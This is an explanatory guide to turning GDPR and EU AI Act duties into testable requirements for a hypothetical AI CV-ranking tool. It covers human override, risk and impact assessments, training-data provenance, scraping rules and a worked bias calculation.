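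The test script installs the release and creates a vacancy without changing any settings. It reads the form's definition from the server, because a hidden field can still collect data. The test fails if the form contains any field outside the approved list. The script then logs in under each type of account and tries to open, search for and export a test application. The assigned recruiter must succeed, since the EDPB also expects data to be available to those who need it. Recruiters on other vacancies, the software company's support staff and visitors without an account must all fail.

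The script should run again after every upgrade, in case a developer has added a feature that is enabled by default. *Recommendations on shaping technology according to GDPR provisions* (2018) noted that products had not usually put data protection first.

The test can pass even if the system collects photographs or dates of birth, because many applicants put them in the CV itself and the test checks only the form's fields. The team could ask applicants to leave such details out, or add a requirement to remove photographs on upload.

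Requirements about fields and users also cover only part of Article 25(2). The 180-day deletion rule covers storage, but the extent of processing needs its own requirement, because the EDPB warns that data necessary for a purpose may not be necessary for every operation. A recruiter needs an email address to invite an applicant, but the language model does not need it to score a CV. The tool should therefore leave the address out of the text it sends to the model.

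### Second derivation: overriding the ranking

Under Article 14(4)(d), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The "or" is better read as giving the choice to the person overseeing the system than to the provider, so the provider has to make each option available.

The AI Act does not define the three verbs, and their everyday meanings overlap. The software company can give each option a distinct meaning for this tool:

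| Option | Meaning in the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Not use | The recruiter reads applications in order of arrival, with scores hidden |
| Disregard | The recruiter invites someone from outside the shortlist and leaves the ranking as it is |
| Override | The recruiter moves an applicant into or out of the shortlist |
| Reverse | The recruiter restores an applicant whom they had rejected because of the score |

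The remaining open term is "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(3) helps, because it ties oversight measures to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. An applicant can lose an interview because of a wrong score, while overriding it takes the recruiter a few seconds. The company therefore decides that recruiters can override a score without a manager's permission and without giving a reason. Requiring a reason would give the employer a better record, but it would also make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing. The product manager and the company's lawyer approve this reading.

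The override requirement is that a recruiter can move any applicant into or out of the shortlist, and that the change lasts until a recruiter alters it. A careless design would undo the recruiter's changes when a late application arrives and the tool recalculates the ranking.

Using a recruiter's account, the tester opens a vacancy with 400 invented applications and moves the applicant ranked 312th onto the shortlist. The tester then adds an application to trigger a new ranking. The test passes if the 312th applicant is still on the shortlist and the recruiter can send an invitation. In a second run, the tester moves an applicant off the shortlist. Because the provision applies "in any particular situation", the tester repeats both runs with the language model service disconnected.

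The employer should test this too. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) expects deployers to run their own acceptance tests. Neither company's test shows whether recruiters will use the power in practice, because that depends on the rest of Article 14.

### The traceability table

A traceability table puts each requirement on one line with its source and its proof. These are three of the tool's rows, with invented identifiers:

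| Provision | Reading and approver | Requirement | Design element | Test passes if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 25(2), amount of data | N-1: four items suffice to choose interviewees; head of recruitment | DEF-1: a new vacancy's form collects only the four approved items | Form template | The server's field list matches the approved list | Report T-1, release 3.2 |
| GDPR Art. 25(2), access | N-2: only assigned recruiters need access; head of recruitment | DEF-2: only assigned recruiters can open, find or export applications | Role permissions | The assigned recruiter succeeds and all others fail | Report T-2, release 3.2 |
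| AI Act Art. 14(4)(d), override | P-1: no permission or reason needed; product manager and lawyer | OVR-1: a recruiter's change to the shortlist lasts until a recruiter alters it | Shortlist stored separately from scores | The change survives a new ranking, with and without the model | Report T-3, release 3.2 |

The company can trace a change in the code back to a duty, but it can also start from the law. If the EDPB revises its guidance on Article 25, the table shows which readings, design elements and tests may have to change.

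Breaux and Antón distinguish a compliant system, which does nothing the law forbids, from an accountable one, which also lets its owner trace each action to the rule that governs it. Software can be compliant by luck, but the company would then struggle to answer an authority's questions or to notice when a change broke a rule.

### Whether splitting loses the purpose of the law

Some researchers object that lists of requirements leave out much of what makes a rule legal. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale cite a comparison of extraction methods by Boella and colleagues, who found that most had no good way to express the unwritten rules and context that influence legal reasoning. A court may read a provision in light of its purpose or weigh competing interests, and a table of actors and actions captures neither. The EDPB's guidelines give the objection some support, since they state that Article 25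 prescribes no specific measures and that a controller must assess the risks case by case even when it relies on standards and best practices.

The usual reply is that a requirement is only the current result of an interpretation, which people can review and revise if it has been recorded. The EDPB also supports this view. A controller can use measurable indicators or explain the reasons for its assessment to show that its measures work, and it must review the measures regularly.

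The word "necessary" in Article 25(2) is a test of both positions. Suppose the employer starts hiring bar staff, and they must be at least 18. DEF-1 leaves out the date of birth, and its test still passes. A manager who sees only the approved list might add the field, since age now matters. But necessity also depends on whether less detailed data would be enough. If it would, the EDPB's guidelines prohibit collecting the more detailed data, and here a yes-or-no question about being at least 18 would normally be enough. Nothing in the list of fields would lead the manager to that question, so the objection is right about the list.

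The record of reading N-1 could help a reviewer decide to approve the yes-or-no question for these vacancies, because it states the purpose and why the employer left out the date of birth. The reviewer can see that the facts have changed and compare the alternatives. After approval, the test runs against the new list. This works only if the record gives specific reasons. An entry such as "needed for recruitment" would justify almost any field and give a reviewer no reasoning to assess.

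Reviewing one field at a time can also miss that the form as a whole collects too much. An employer could have a good reason for each of 15 fields and still collect far more than it needs to choose interviewees. The EDPB tells controllers to consider the volume of data as well as its type and level of detail, so someone has to review the whole form. That review can have its own row in the traceability table, with a named reviewer and a date instead of an automated test. The reviewer also needs the authority to remove fields that colleagues have already approved.

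## Risk management and impact assessments

No article of the AI Act or the GDPR mentions applicants who took time off to raise a child, yet the ranking tool might place them below equally qualified people. Splitting provisions into requirements would never reveal this problem. Both laws therefore oblige companies to look for such harms themselves, using three procedures:

| | Risk management system | Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) |
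|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | AI Act Article 9 | GDPR Article 35 | AI Act Article 27 |
| Who does it | Provider | Controller | Some deployers |
| Trigger | Any high-risk system, throughout its life | Processing likely to put people at high risk | First use of certain high-risk systems |
| What goes in | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, tests, data from use | Purposes, data flows, necessity, risks, safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, and on whom |
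| What comes out | Measures, and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | A decision to proceed, change the plan, consult the authority or stop | A completed questionnaire, with plans for oversight and complaints |
| Who sees it | Authorities on request; deployers receive the instructions for use | The authority, on request or if high risk remains | The market surveillance authority |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for the ranking tool | Now | 2 December 2027 |

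### The provider's cycle under Article 9

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* requires the software company to repeat a risk management cycle for as long as the tool is in use. The company identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. It evaluates the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any that monitoring reveals after release. It then adopts measures to address these risks.

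Known risks are easy to collect, for example from complaints about an earlier release. Foreseeable risks are harder to find, and the Act doesn't specify how hard the company must look. Developers could search for them with help from recruiters, an employment lawyer and someone who has returned to work after a long break.

Misuse here means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon to review them may reject everyone ranked below 20th without reading their applications. The Act is unclear about whether risk management measures must cover misuse. Article 9(2) requires measures against the risks identified for intended use, whereas Article 9(5) refers to all the risks identified and evaluated in the cycle. The company would be unwise to rely on the narrower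 wording, because unread rejections could well cause much of the tool's harm.

Article 9(3) of the AI Act limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, cannot fix the problems caused when an employer halves its recruitment team, but it must consider the training and experience it can expect users to have. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm vulnerable groups, including people under 18, whom employers might use it to assess for apprenticeships.

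Article 9(5) puts the measures in an order of preference:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls for risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

A warning in the manual is usually the cheapest measure, so the company needs to record why it could not change the design instead. Article 9(4) also requires the company to take into account that measures can interfere with each other. The risk that remains after the measures, called the *residual risk*, must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

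### The controller's assessment under the GDPR

The employer needs to complete its DPIA before putting real job applications into the tool. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) lists three situations that always require an assessment. One is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ranking applicants for interview probably qualifies. European regulators use nine criteria for less obvious cases, and meeting two is normally enough to require a DPIA. The tool meets several, including scoring people and using innovative technology.

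A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess its necessity, its proportionality and the risks to people, and set out the safeguards. The employer must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek applicants' views "where appropriate". If high risk remains after the safeguards, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases. The employer must review the assessment when the risk changes.

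In March 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft DPIA template for consultation. Comments closed on 9 June, and the EDPB plans for every national authority to adopt the final version or make its own template compatible with it. No final version appeared to be available by early December.

The draft separates risks that come from bugs, wrong access rights or attacks from those that exist, in the words of the EDPB's explainer, "even if everything works exactly as designed". Engineers easily confuse the two. A ranking that consistently marks down applicants for career breaks may belong in the second group, and it would not be recorded as a bug because the software works as its developers built it.

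### Whether a private employer owes a FRIA

A private company that uses an AI hiring tool to fill its own vacancies normally does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires one from public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses the tool to hire accountants must therefore carry one out.

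A private hospital is harder to classify. The wording appears to cover one that provides a public service, even if it uses the tool only to hire its own staff, because the condition depends on the kind of organisation, not on how it uses the tool.

A covered deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected and the specific risks to them. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

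The AI Office has drafted the questionnaire for this assessment, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. An accompanying draft notice gives guidance on who is covered, so the hospital should check it before relying on its own reading.

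An employer not covered by Article 27 can still do the assessment voluntarily. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says the assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards. The employer should therefore start before it signs the purchase contract, while it can still ask for changes or choose another product.

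### Scoring harms to rights

Safety engineers often rate the likelihood and severity of a hazard from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. This works fairly well for brakes, because manufacturers can count failures and compare injuries, but poorly for rights, partly because the numbers are only ranks. If a hiring tool very rarely reveals an applicant's HIV status to a hiring manager, the risk might score 1 × 5 = 5. If it makes nearly every applicant retype a phone number, that risk might also score 5 (5 × 1), though few people would call the two equal. A footnote in the EDPB's template addresses this problem by allowing a controller to treat a very severe risk as unacceptable however unlikely it is.

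Likelihood also depends on whether one considers a single applicant or all of them. Suppose the tool wrongly denies an interview to one applicant in 200 (an illustrative figure). The risk to each applicant is low, but across 20,000 applications a year, about 100 people wrongly miss an interview. They rarely learn why they were rejected, so the company cannot rely on complaints to estimate the rate.

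Adding up or averaging scores is also a problem, because good security could then offset discrimination. Under discrimination law, an employer must be able to justify a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if that disadvantage scores below 6.

One argument for scoring risks is that the AI Act itself defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Scores can also help a team with 60 risks decide which to tackle first, and rating each risk before and after a measure makes the team's reasoning easier to challenge. Many practitioners also need some structure. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in fields including employment, and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

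A method by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero also uses ratings, but does not calculate with them or produce an overall number. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, wrote it for researchers seeking EU funding, and it is not official EU guidance. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, each right gets its own rating of low, medium, high or very high. It takes into account the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of repairing the damage.

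The Catalan data protection authority has released free software based on a related model from a working group led by Mantelero. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users give four ratings for each affected right and add measures to reduce the risk, and the software then recalculates the residual risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

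That warning applies to any rating scale. FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in a DPIA as low and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR. Ratings are useful for sorting risks, and rating each right separately avoids the worst problems with combining scores. But a reviewer can only test a rating if the assessment gives the reasons next to it.

### One register for three procedures

A *risk register* is a list of risks with their causes, measures and owners. Much of its content, including the description of the system, the groups affected, the measures and the test evidence, can serve all three procedures. The 2024 wording of Article 27, still visible in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, provided that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The AI Omnibus made reuse easier by letting a deployer cross-refer to the DPIA or copy in the relevant parts.

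The conclusions of the DPIA and the FRIA have to stay separate, partly because discrimination can be overlooked in a DPIA. Rijo reports Mantelero's finding that DPIAs in practice give limited attention to rights other than data protection. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with one shared description of the project, then tests separately whether each assessment is necessary.

The ranking tool's risk register also needs information from both the software company and the employers. The software company knows how the scoring works but not how busy each employer's recruiters are. Employers have that information and know their vacancies, but they may never see the prompt. The software company can give each risk a permanent number and share the entries that employers need, without details that would help an attacker. Each employer can then add its own causes, measures and rating. In similar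 cases, a deployer that must carry out a FRIA may rely on an assessment the provider has already made, but it remains responsible for updating its own.

The procedures also follow different schedules. The software company reviews its entries during development and after release. The employer must have its DPIA ready before processing starts and a FRIA ready before first use. A new release can therefore reopen both the software company's entry and the employer's DPIA, while a change in the employer's hiring process may reopen only the DPIA.

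### Career breaks in the register

Suppose the software company records career breaks as risk R-14. The team creates 200 pairs of invented CVs. Both CVs in a pair show the same skills and total experience, but one has a two-year gap. In 30 pairs, only the CV without the gap reaches the shortlist, and in 4 pairs, only the CV with the gap does. The language model appears to treat gaps as a weakness, although the job description does not mention them. (The figures and entries are illustrative.)

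The people affected include parents, carers and people who have been seriously ill. Because women take more career breaks than men to care for children, the ranking could amount to indirect sex discrimination. A career gap can also suggest illness, which raises data protection concerns.

The company first changes the design so that ordinary code calculates each applicant's years of relevant experience and the model receives that total instead of the dates. On a new test, only the CV without the gap reaches the shortlist in 6 pairs, and only the CV with the gap does in 5. But when the cover letter mentions the break, the counts are 14 and 5, so some of the risk remains. The company then adds a control. For each vacancy, the recruiter also reads ten randomly chosen applications from below the shortlist, with the scores hidden. Finally, the company describes the remaining effect in the instructions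 for employers.

Without the dates, the model can no longer distinguish recent experience from old, so the company has to check whether its scores become less accurate for jobs where recent practice matters.

| R-14 | Software company, Article 9 | Employer, GDPR Article 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Model treats gaps as a weakness | Same; vacancy text also asks for "continuous experience" |
| People affected | Parents, carers, people who have been ill | Same; about 60 of 400 applicants |
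| Rating before new measures | Non-discrimination: high | Non-discrimination: high; data protection: medium |
| Measures | Dates removed, random sample, instructions | Phrase deleted from vacancy; recruiters given time to read the sample |
| Residual rating | Non-discrimination: medium, because letters still reveal breaks | Non-discrimination: medium, until the first samples are reviewed; data protection: low |
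| Owner | Product manager | Head of recruitment |
| Accepted by | Managing director, for this release | Managing director, for this use |

A city council using the tool could reuse most of the employer's column in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but it would have to add how often it will use the tool and how a rejected applicant can complain.

The measures do not help someone whose break left them with fewer years of experience, since the total still counts against them. Whether that is fair depends on whether the job needs those years, which the employer has to decide for each vacancy.

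### What counts as acceptable, and who decides

The AI Act sets no level of acceptable risk. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", which the final text changed to "as far as technically feasible". Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may take cost into account. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the term to proportionality and to the principle in safety regulation that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That principle allows a company to reject a measure whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit.

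For R-14, the software company could stop sending cover letters to the model. This is technically feasible and would remove most of the remaining effect, but the tool would also miss qualifications that applicants mention only in their letters. On a strict reading of "technically feasible", the company must stop sending them. If proportionality is also considered, the company can keep the letters, provided it records what it would lose by removing them. The proportionality reading seems more plausible, because Article 9 also calls for "appropriate" measures and a balance between requirements, but no court has settled this.

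The company can set its acceptance rule before it tests, so that it doesn't adjust the rule to fit the results. For example, it might refuse to release the tool if any right still has a high rating, and require the managing director to give written reasons for accepting any medium rating.

Article 9 does not specify who makes the judgement, but the duty is the provider's, so the provider decides first and an authority may later disagree. For a DPIA, the EDPB expects formal approval by a responsible official, such as a managing director or CEO. The data protection officer advises but does not decide. Applicants bear the risk, and their agreement is not required, but the EDPB's template requires an employer that did not consult them to explain why.

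The software company's acceptance of the residual risk does not bind the employer. If the employer still considers the risk high, it can demand changes, abandon the tool or consult the data protection authority. Article 9 of the AI Act gives the software company no equivalent right to ask an authority whether the residual risk is acceptable before it sells the tool.

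## Training and test data

The career-break test used invented CVs, but the software company also has access to real ones. Suppose its product team wants to train the next version of the ranking tool on 12,000 past applications that employers uploaded for their own vacancies. The company also needs a set of applications on which to test each release. (All figures for the ranking tool here are illustrative.)

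A dataset can satisfy either the GDPR or the AI Act and still fail the other. If 1,000 software developers in Dublin freely agreed to let a company use their CVs, the company would have a sound basis under the GDPR but a poor dataset for ranking nurses in Vienna. Copying every CV on the web would cover far more occupations but would be hard to justify under the GDPR.

### What each law requires of a dataset

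The GDPR's rules on legal basis, purpose, minimisation and storage apply to every real CV in a dataset. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. The provider must examine where the data came from, how the team prepared it, what is missing and whether it is biased. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

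Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, compare the two laws across nine aspects of data quality. The comparison is a useful starting point, though one entry says that Article 10 requires error-free datasets, which is stricter than the law. For an engineer, the main duties translate into these controls:

| Question | GDPR | AI Act, Article 10 | Pipeline control |
|---|---|---|---|
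| Where did the data come from, and what was it for? | Legal basis, purpose limitation | Origin, and original purpose of personal data | Provenance record |
| Does the model need every field? | Minimisation | Relevance to the intended purpose | Collection filter, written reason for each field |
| What has the team changed? | Accuracy | Labelling, cleaning, enrichment | Versioned scripts, labelling instructions |
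| Whom does the data leave out? | No direct rule | Representativeness, gaps | Coverage report |
| Does it disadvantage a group? | Fairness | Examination for bias, and measures against it | Bias check |
| When must the data go? | Storage limitation | No deletion date | Deletion date on every copy |

A provenance record is a short file that stays with the dataset. It lists the source, the collection date, what applicants were told, the legal basis and the permitted uses. The training job can read this file and exit if training is not a permitted use. The 12,000 applications were originally collected to fill a vacancy, so someone has to establish that training is compatible with that purpose. Article 6 of the GDPR lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes and the consequences for the applicants.

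Each field needs its own written reason. Job titles help the model match experience to a vacancy, so the filter keeps them. A home postcode has no such reason and can suggest ethnic origin, so the filter removes it. The filter should run when the company exports the data, so that removed fields never reach the training store and need no protection there.

Suppose the team prepares the data by labelling each past application "invited" or "not invited", then trains the model to predict the label. This assumes that an invitation shows suitability, but the label records a recruiter's decision, which may have been prejudiced. Article 10 requires the provider to formulate such assumptions, so a reviewer can reject this one before training starts.

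A coverage report compares the dataset with the intended purpose. The ranking tool is meant for applications in English and German, so if only 600 of the dataset's 12,000 applications are in German, the report records a gap. The company can collect more German applications or remove German from the stated purpose.

Every copy of the data has to keep the original's deletion date. A training table that combines three files can take the earliest of their dates. The trained model may still contain personal data after the table is deleted, so that has to be assessed separately.

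### Where the records break down

These controls depend on records that survive as data passes between teams. Wang and Groth interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025, for about an hour each. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, health and retail, and four did legal and compliance work in the audit industry. Because people may be reluctant to admit failings, the researchers also asked participants how their teams would handle three hypothetical situations: a model performed worse for a particular group, managers wanted to use a promising dataset of unclear origin, and a regulator asked for evidence about training data.

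Most participants treated the GDPR as routine but knew less about the AI Act. Their records were often fragmented. One data scientist joked that recreating a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Versioning tools showed what had changed but not why, so teams had to reconstruct the reasons for using a field. The same data scientist called this "detective work we shouldn't have to do". He or she also spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report.

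Deletion was a particular weakness because teams could remove a person from the main table, but traces remained in derived features, old datasets and intermediate extracts. An inherited deletion date is meant to prevent this, but it works only if each processing step passes the date on.

Several participants said they would block a dataset of unclear origin until someone established its legal basis. Others admitted that they sometimes put deadlines first, and one said they might experiment with the dataset to see whether it helped. Requiring a provenance record before a training job can start makes it harder to run such an experiment unnoticed.

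Some of the trouble came from unclear responsibilities. An analyst recalled that the data and legal teams each thought the other was overseeing certain procedures. Lawyers and engineers also understood "accuracy" differently. Engineers looked at statistical patterns, but lawyers meant correct personal records, and a training set with a very low error rate can still list the wrong degree for an applicant.

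The study cannot show how common these problems are. Wang and Groth recruited participants through professional networks and events, their sample leans towards large companies, and they relied on participants' accounts without seeing the systems. None of the participants listed recruitment software as their main work. But large companies have more staff for this work than a software firm with 150 people, so the smaller firm has little reason to expect better records by default.

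### The three-part test for legitimate interest

The software company needs its own legal basis for training on the 12,000 applications. It could ask for consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants may worry that refusing will count against them. The main alternative is legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The company must meet three conditions:

1. The company, or someone else, has a legitimate interest.
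2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. Lawyers call this the *balancing test*.

The first condition is usually the easiest to meet. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the EDPB has accepted that developing a conversational agent and detecting fraud are legitimate interests. Building a better ranking tool should qualify too.

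Engineers can supply much of the evidence for necessity. The team could train on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 applications and compare the results. If the ranking stops improving at 4,000, the company will find it hard to show that the other 8,000 are necessary. It should also try invented or pseudonymised CVs, since using the original CVs isn't necessary if a less intrusive method works as well.

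The balancing test considers the kind of data, the effect on people and what they could reasonably expect. Someone who applies for a job at a hospital expects the hospital to read their CV, but probably doesn't expect a software company to train a product on it. Safeguards can shift the balance. The company could tell applicants in advance, let them opt out before training starts and remove contact details. Opting out after training does little, because removing one person's data from a model is difficult.

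CVs often contain special category data, such as a disability or trade union membership. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. Even if the company passes all three parts of the legitimate interest test, it would have to filter out this data or find an exception.

### Filters for scraped data

If the company scraped public career profiles (copied them automatically from websites) to fill its gap in German CVs, the EDPB's draft guidelines would apply. They cover private organisations that scrape personal data to train or fine-tune generative AI, or that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. They exclude data an organisation already holds, such as the 12,000 applications, but the same legitimate interest test applies to those applications.

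The draft recommends measures at several points in the pipeline:

| Stage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data; define precise criteria; exclude categories such as bank transactions or location; avoid sites used mainly by minors and sites that oppose scraping |
| After collection | Remove recognisable formats such as phone and social security numbers; replace real data with synthetic data where feasible; anonymise or pseudonymise |
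| Before training | Prefer reliable sources; timestamp the data; check random samples for errors |
| Development and use | Test whether the model reproduces personal data; filter and monitor its output |

A website's owner can signal opposition with a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should not access. The owner can also use a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out.

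The first stage matters most, because a crawler with loose instructions can start from a short list of addresses and keep adding links until the company no longer knows what it has collected. For the German profiles, precise criteria might limit the crawler to three career sites and to the sections on work history and education.

Filters that look for fixed formats can catch a phone number but not a sentence such as "I returned to work after chemotherapy". The company would need a classifier or a human reader to catch that sentence, and both make mistakes. The company could plant such sentences in a test set and count how many the filter misses.

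Other safeguards that count in the balancing test include collecting only pages that need no login, setting time limits, publishing the sources and offering an opt-out. Users' reasonable expectations also depend partly on the website. PPC Land describes two of the draft's examples. Users of an open platform can reasonably expect AI developers to collect their posts if the platform permits scraping and warns them about it, but not if it blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development with user data. The absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

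The developer must also inform people, and the draft's examples show when it must contact them individually. In one example, a developer collects 20 years of posts without direct identifiers. Writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, so a public privacy notice can be enough. In another, a developer uses two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with names and email addresses, and should write to each of them. Career profiles with contact details look more like the second case, although the number of profiles could matter too.

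For special category data that a scraper collects unintentionally, the EDPB relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to some AI developers if they try to keep such data out, delete what they find and prevent the model from revealing it. The reasoning does not cover developers that deliberately collect such data.

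### Objections to the draft, and its status

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the comparison with search engines is weak because a search engine can remove a result for one person in a way anyone can verify, while a developer cannot remove a person's data from a trained model this way. It adds that output filters only hide the data, so they should not count as reducing the intrusion. This objection is persuasive for output filters but much less so for filters applied before collection, because a model cannot learn from a page that the developer never copied.

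Privacy World also points out that, under the draft, developers should define and exclude data even though they may learn what it contains only after collecting it. It concludes that compliance in practice means documenting diligence. That is a fair description of broad crawling, but a company that scrapes three career sites can inspect samples first, so it has less excuse for not knowing what it will collect.

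Other critics disagree about whether the draft is too strict or too lax. Zyte, which sells scraping services and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* to the legal weight given to robots.txt. EPIC, an American privacy group, wants the EDPB to state that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers that scrape for general resale. Their datasets can reach AI developers without anyone having applied the recommended filters at the start. A company that buys German profiles from a broker therefore needs the collection history in its provenance record, and has a reason to reject the data if that history is missing.

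The EDPB closed its consultation on 30 October 2026, and no final version appeared to be available by early December. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes a four-page summary from October that turns the draft into checklists for developers. The summary is easier to use but leaves out the legal reasoning and is just as provisional. A team that builds filters from either document should record that it used version 1.0.

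### Collecting less and checking for bias

The employer's form collects four items, none of which is ethnic origin. That is good data minimisation, but it means nobody can calculate whether the tool shortlists one ethnic group less often than another. Guessing ethnic origin from names does not solve the problem, because the guesses are often wrong and can themselves be special category data.

Only some bias checks raise this conflict. Using data on ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation requires an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so comparing shortlisting rates for men and women needs a legal basis but no such exception.

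The AI Act has allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias since 2024, originally under Article 10(5). The AI Omnibus moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the recitals, deployers can cause bias too, and detecting it is a substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

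Article 4a already applies, so the software company can start checking before its Article 10 duties begin in December 2027. The employer may also run a check, but the article does not require it to. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so both companies need a legal basis and must inform applicants. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 now refers to Article 4a in its provision that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

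Processing must be "strictly necessary" and meet six conditions. Suppose the employer invites applicants to state their ethnic origin on a separate, voluntary form:

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | Control for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | A report on what tests with invented CVs could not show |
| (b) Limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Answers stored under codes, out of reach of the training job |
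| (c) Access only for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Two named analysts, with a log of every query |
| (d) No transfer to other parties or access by them | The check runs on the employer's system, and only totals leave it |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | A deletion date, and earlier deletion when the team closes the case |
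| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary | An entry in the employer's record of processing |

Under condition (a), the company starts with invented CVs. It can repeat the paired test it used for career breaks, this time changing only the name. But real applicants from different groups may also differ in their schools, phrasing and career paths. If the company suspects that the tool reacts to these patterns, it has a specific reason to look at results for real applicants.

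Condition (d) is hard to apply if the software company hosts the tool. The GDPR does not count a processor as a "third party", but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which could include processors. Keeping the answers on the employer's own system avoids this uncertainty. The answers must also be kept out of the text that the tool sends to the language model.

Condition (e) requires the team to delete the test data, so the team cannot repeat the same test on later releases. It can write fictional CVs that reproduce the fault it found and keep them as a permanent test. These CVs won't reveal a new kind of bias, so the employer may have to collect answers again to test for one.

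The Commission proposed to widen the rule by letting providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use such data with "appropriate safeguards", according to a summary published by the Council of the EU. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted to keep the test of strict necessity, set clear limits on the scope and require robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The final text applies strict necessity and the six conditions to everyone. It still covers any AI system or model, but the list of relevant biases excludes trivial ones.

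### A worked bias check

Over a year, the tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 24 of 200 in group B. The rates are 20% and 12%, a gap of 8 percentage points. Chance alone could produce some difference, so the analyst calculates the standard error of the gap:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. If the analyst repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Zero lies outside the interval found here, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the observed gap.

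Suppose group B has only 25 applicants, of whom the tool shortlists 3. The rates are still 20% and 12%, but the interval runs from about −5 to 21 points, so the tool might favour group B slightly or put it at a severe disadvantage. The formula is also unreliable with so few people. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about −10 to 16 points, which also doesn't show which group the tool favours.

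The employer should do this arithmetic before it collects data on anyone's ethnic origin. It needs about 160 people in group B for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points at these rates. If it expects only 25, collecting their answers would expose sensitive data without reliably showing whether a gap exists, and that collection is hard to describe as strictly necessary. It could instead combine results from several years, if the tool and the retention period allow it, or use invented CVs. It also needs to know who declined the voluntary form, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

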